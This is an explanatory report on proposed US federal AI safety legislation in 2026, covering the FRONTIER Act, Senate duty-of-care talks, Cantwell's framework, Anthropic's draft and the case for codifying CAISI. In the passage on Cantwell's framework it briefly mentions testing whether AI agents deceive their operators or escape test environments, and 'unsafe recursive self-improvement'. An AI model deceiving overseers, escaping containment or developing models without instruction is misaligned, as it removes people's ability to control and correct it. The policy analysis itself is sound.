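*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The line is enough to create the position, but it provides only that the Secretary appoints the official and sets no term or qualifications. A future Secretary could appoint someone with no interest in enforcing the act, or leave the position empty while the deadlines passed.

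Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report a danger to the Under Secretary through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill would not protect them from losing their jobs. The post also warns that the bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws even though courts might strike down the federal replacement.

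Others thought the sponsors had listened. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser welcomed its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions but wanted some improvements.

In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pushing for a committee vote in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted new rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

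### Competing plans in the Senate

Senators were working on a different approach. In September, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a bill with two Republicans, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the talks.

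The senators discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the version described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither Biden's order nor Trump's had given the government an open power to block a release.

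On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, available from ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The last demand conflicted with the draft. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that negotiations had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

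Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The department has nuclear expertise and classified facilities that NIST lacks, but the proposal would add another testing body to a system already divided between CAISI and the NSA.

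### Cantwell's framework

On 7 October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation. They go well beyond the voluntary standards in the bill she had sponsored with Young. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and the government and outside groups would continuously test those models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would check that developers complied.

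A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government experts might check whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while an outside group might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. This division is sensible because only the first kind of test requires much classified knowledge.

Developers would also have to report serious failures, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Cantwell left the penalties for later negotiations. The framework has no legislative text, so it matters mainly as a guide to what she would seek as committee chair.

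### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require model evaluators to hold a government licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

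A court hearing would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in June, when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 by letter. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet in a test carried out before release, because the harm has not begun and may depend on what someone does with the model months later. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

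### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Main federal role | Demands on developers | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 (Young and Cantwell) | Codified center at NIST | Voluntary testing standards | Introduced in the Senate |
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | Codified center at NIST | No compulsory audits | Approved by House Science Committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI runs evaluations and licenses auditors | Public risk frameworks, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft |
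| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | New Under Secretary writes rules and licenses auditors | Risk frameworks, incident reports, audits | Pending in House committee |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Commerce Secretary enforces a duty of care | Proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm | Stalled in late September |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST sets standards; government shares the testing | Continuous testing, audits, incident reports | Principles only |
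| Anthropic's draft | Government can ask a court to block a model | Outside evaluation | Under revision in October |

Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Congress's recent record gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. In mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent.

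The annual defence bill offers another route, because Congress passes it nearly every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. The 2020 law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed this way, in a defence bill enacted over Trump's veto. In early December 2026 the best-known AI dispute over the bill was about chip exports (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, 2026). There was no clear sign of a provision writing CAISI into law, although negotiators could still add one.

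Congress had recognized CAISI only temporarily, through instructions in annual appropriations that do not require the Commerce Department to keep the office open.

The next Congress may be more eager to regulate, but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for a light law that both sides could accept. A bill that only codified CAISI would fit that description better than Cantwell's framework or a power to block models.

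### What a statute would have prevented in 2026

The argument for codifying CAISI is that its protection now depends on goodwill. Under a statute, the office could not lawfully be closed without a repeal, and its supporters would have a stronger claim when Congress divides up NIST's money. Lewis's finding about political turnover suggests the risk of closure is greatest after an election, so a statute would be most useful if it passed before the next change of party.

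Codification would have helped less with the problems CAISI actually had in 2026. The Commerce Department could still have changed its directors, since the Secretary can generally dismiss officials the Secretary appoints. The White House could still have restricted CAISI's reports unless the law required the center to publish them. Senator Budd would have had a firmer basis for his complaint, but not necessarily a right to the reports. Executive Order 14409 would still have given the NSA the power to decide which models are covered.

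Congress could deal with much of this by adding a few clauses that give the director a fixed term, require publication of unclassified results except where they would help an attacker, and set a minimum for the center's budget instead of a maximum. The publication requirement and the budget minimum look more realistic than the fixed term, because presidents usually resist limits on their power to dismiss officials and courts may not uphold such limits.

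### Whether a weak law is worth having

Critics can reply that a weak law would be worse than waiting. If Congress authorises $20 million and limits the number of experts, budget officials may treat those figures as the office's normal size for six years. Members may also feel they have dealt with AI testing and turn to other issues. Changing the law later would require Congress to pass another bill and the president to sign it.

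This objection is stronger against detailed rules than against codifying the office. A revenue threshold or a numerical definition of catastrophe can become outdated quickly. Under the June draft's definition, a foreseeable risk of injuring 40 people and causing $900 million in damage would not be catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act handles the problem better by leaving more to regulations, which the Under Secretary could revise without a new law. A short statute that creates a testing center and describes its purpose broadly would fix little in place except the budget, and CAISI's budget was already stuck at $10 million without a statute.

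Giving up state laws in exchange for a federal system is the more serious drawback. Under the June draft, the bar on state laws would last three years whether or not the federal system worked. If the Commerce Department took a year to license auditors, or never received the money to do so, states would have lost their own rules with little federal oversight in their place. This is a realistic worry because the Action Plan gave CAISI tasks without funding them. Congress could reduce the risk by delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect and ending it if they lapsed.

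Supporters of the trade reasonably argue that refusing any preemption may mean having no compulsory audits at all, because developers want one national standard and many Republicans will not vote for new duties without one. That argument concerns audits, however, and the House Science Committee's unanimous approval of H.R. 9363, which does not override any state's AI laws, suggests that Congress does not need the trade just to keep the testing office open. Party leaders may still prefer to hold the popular bill back to win votes for a larger package.
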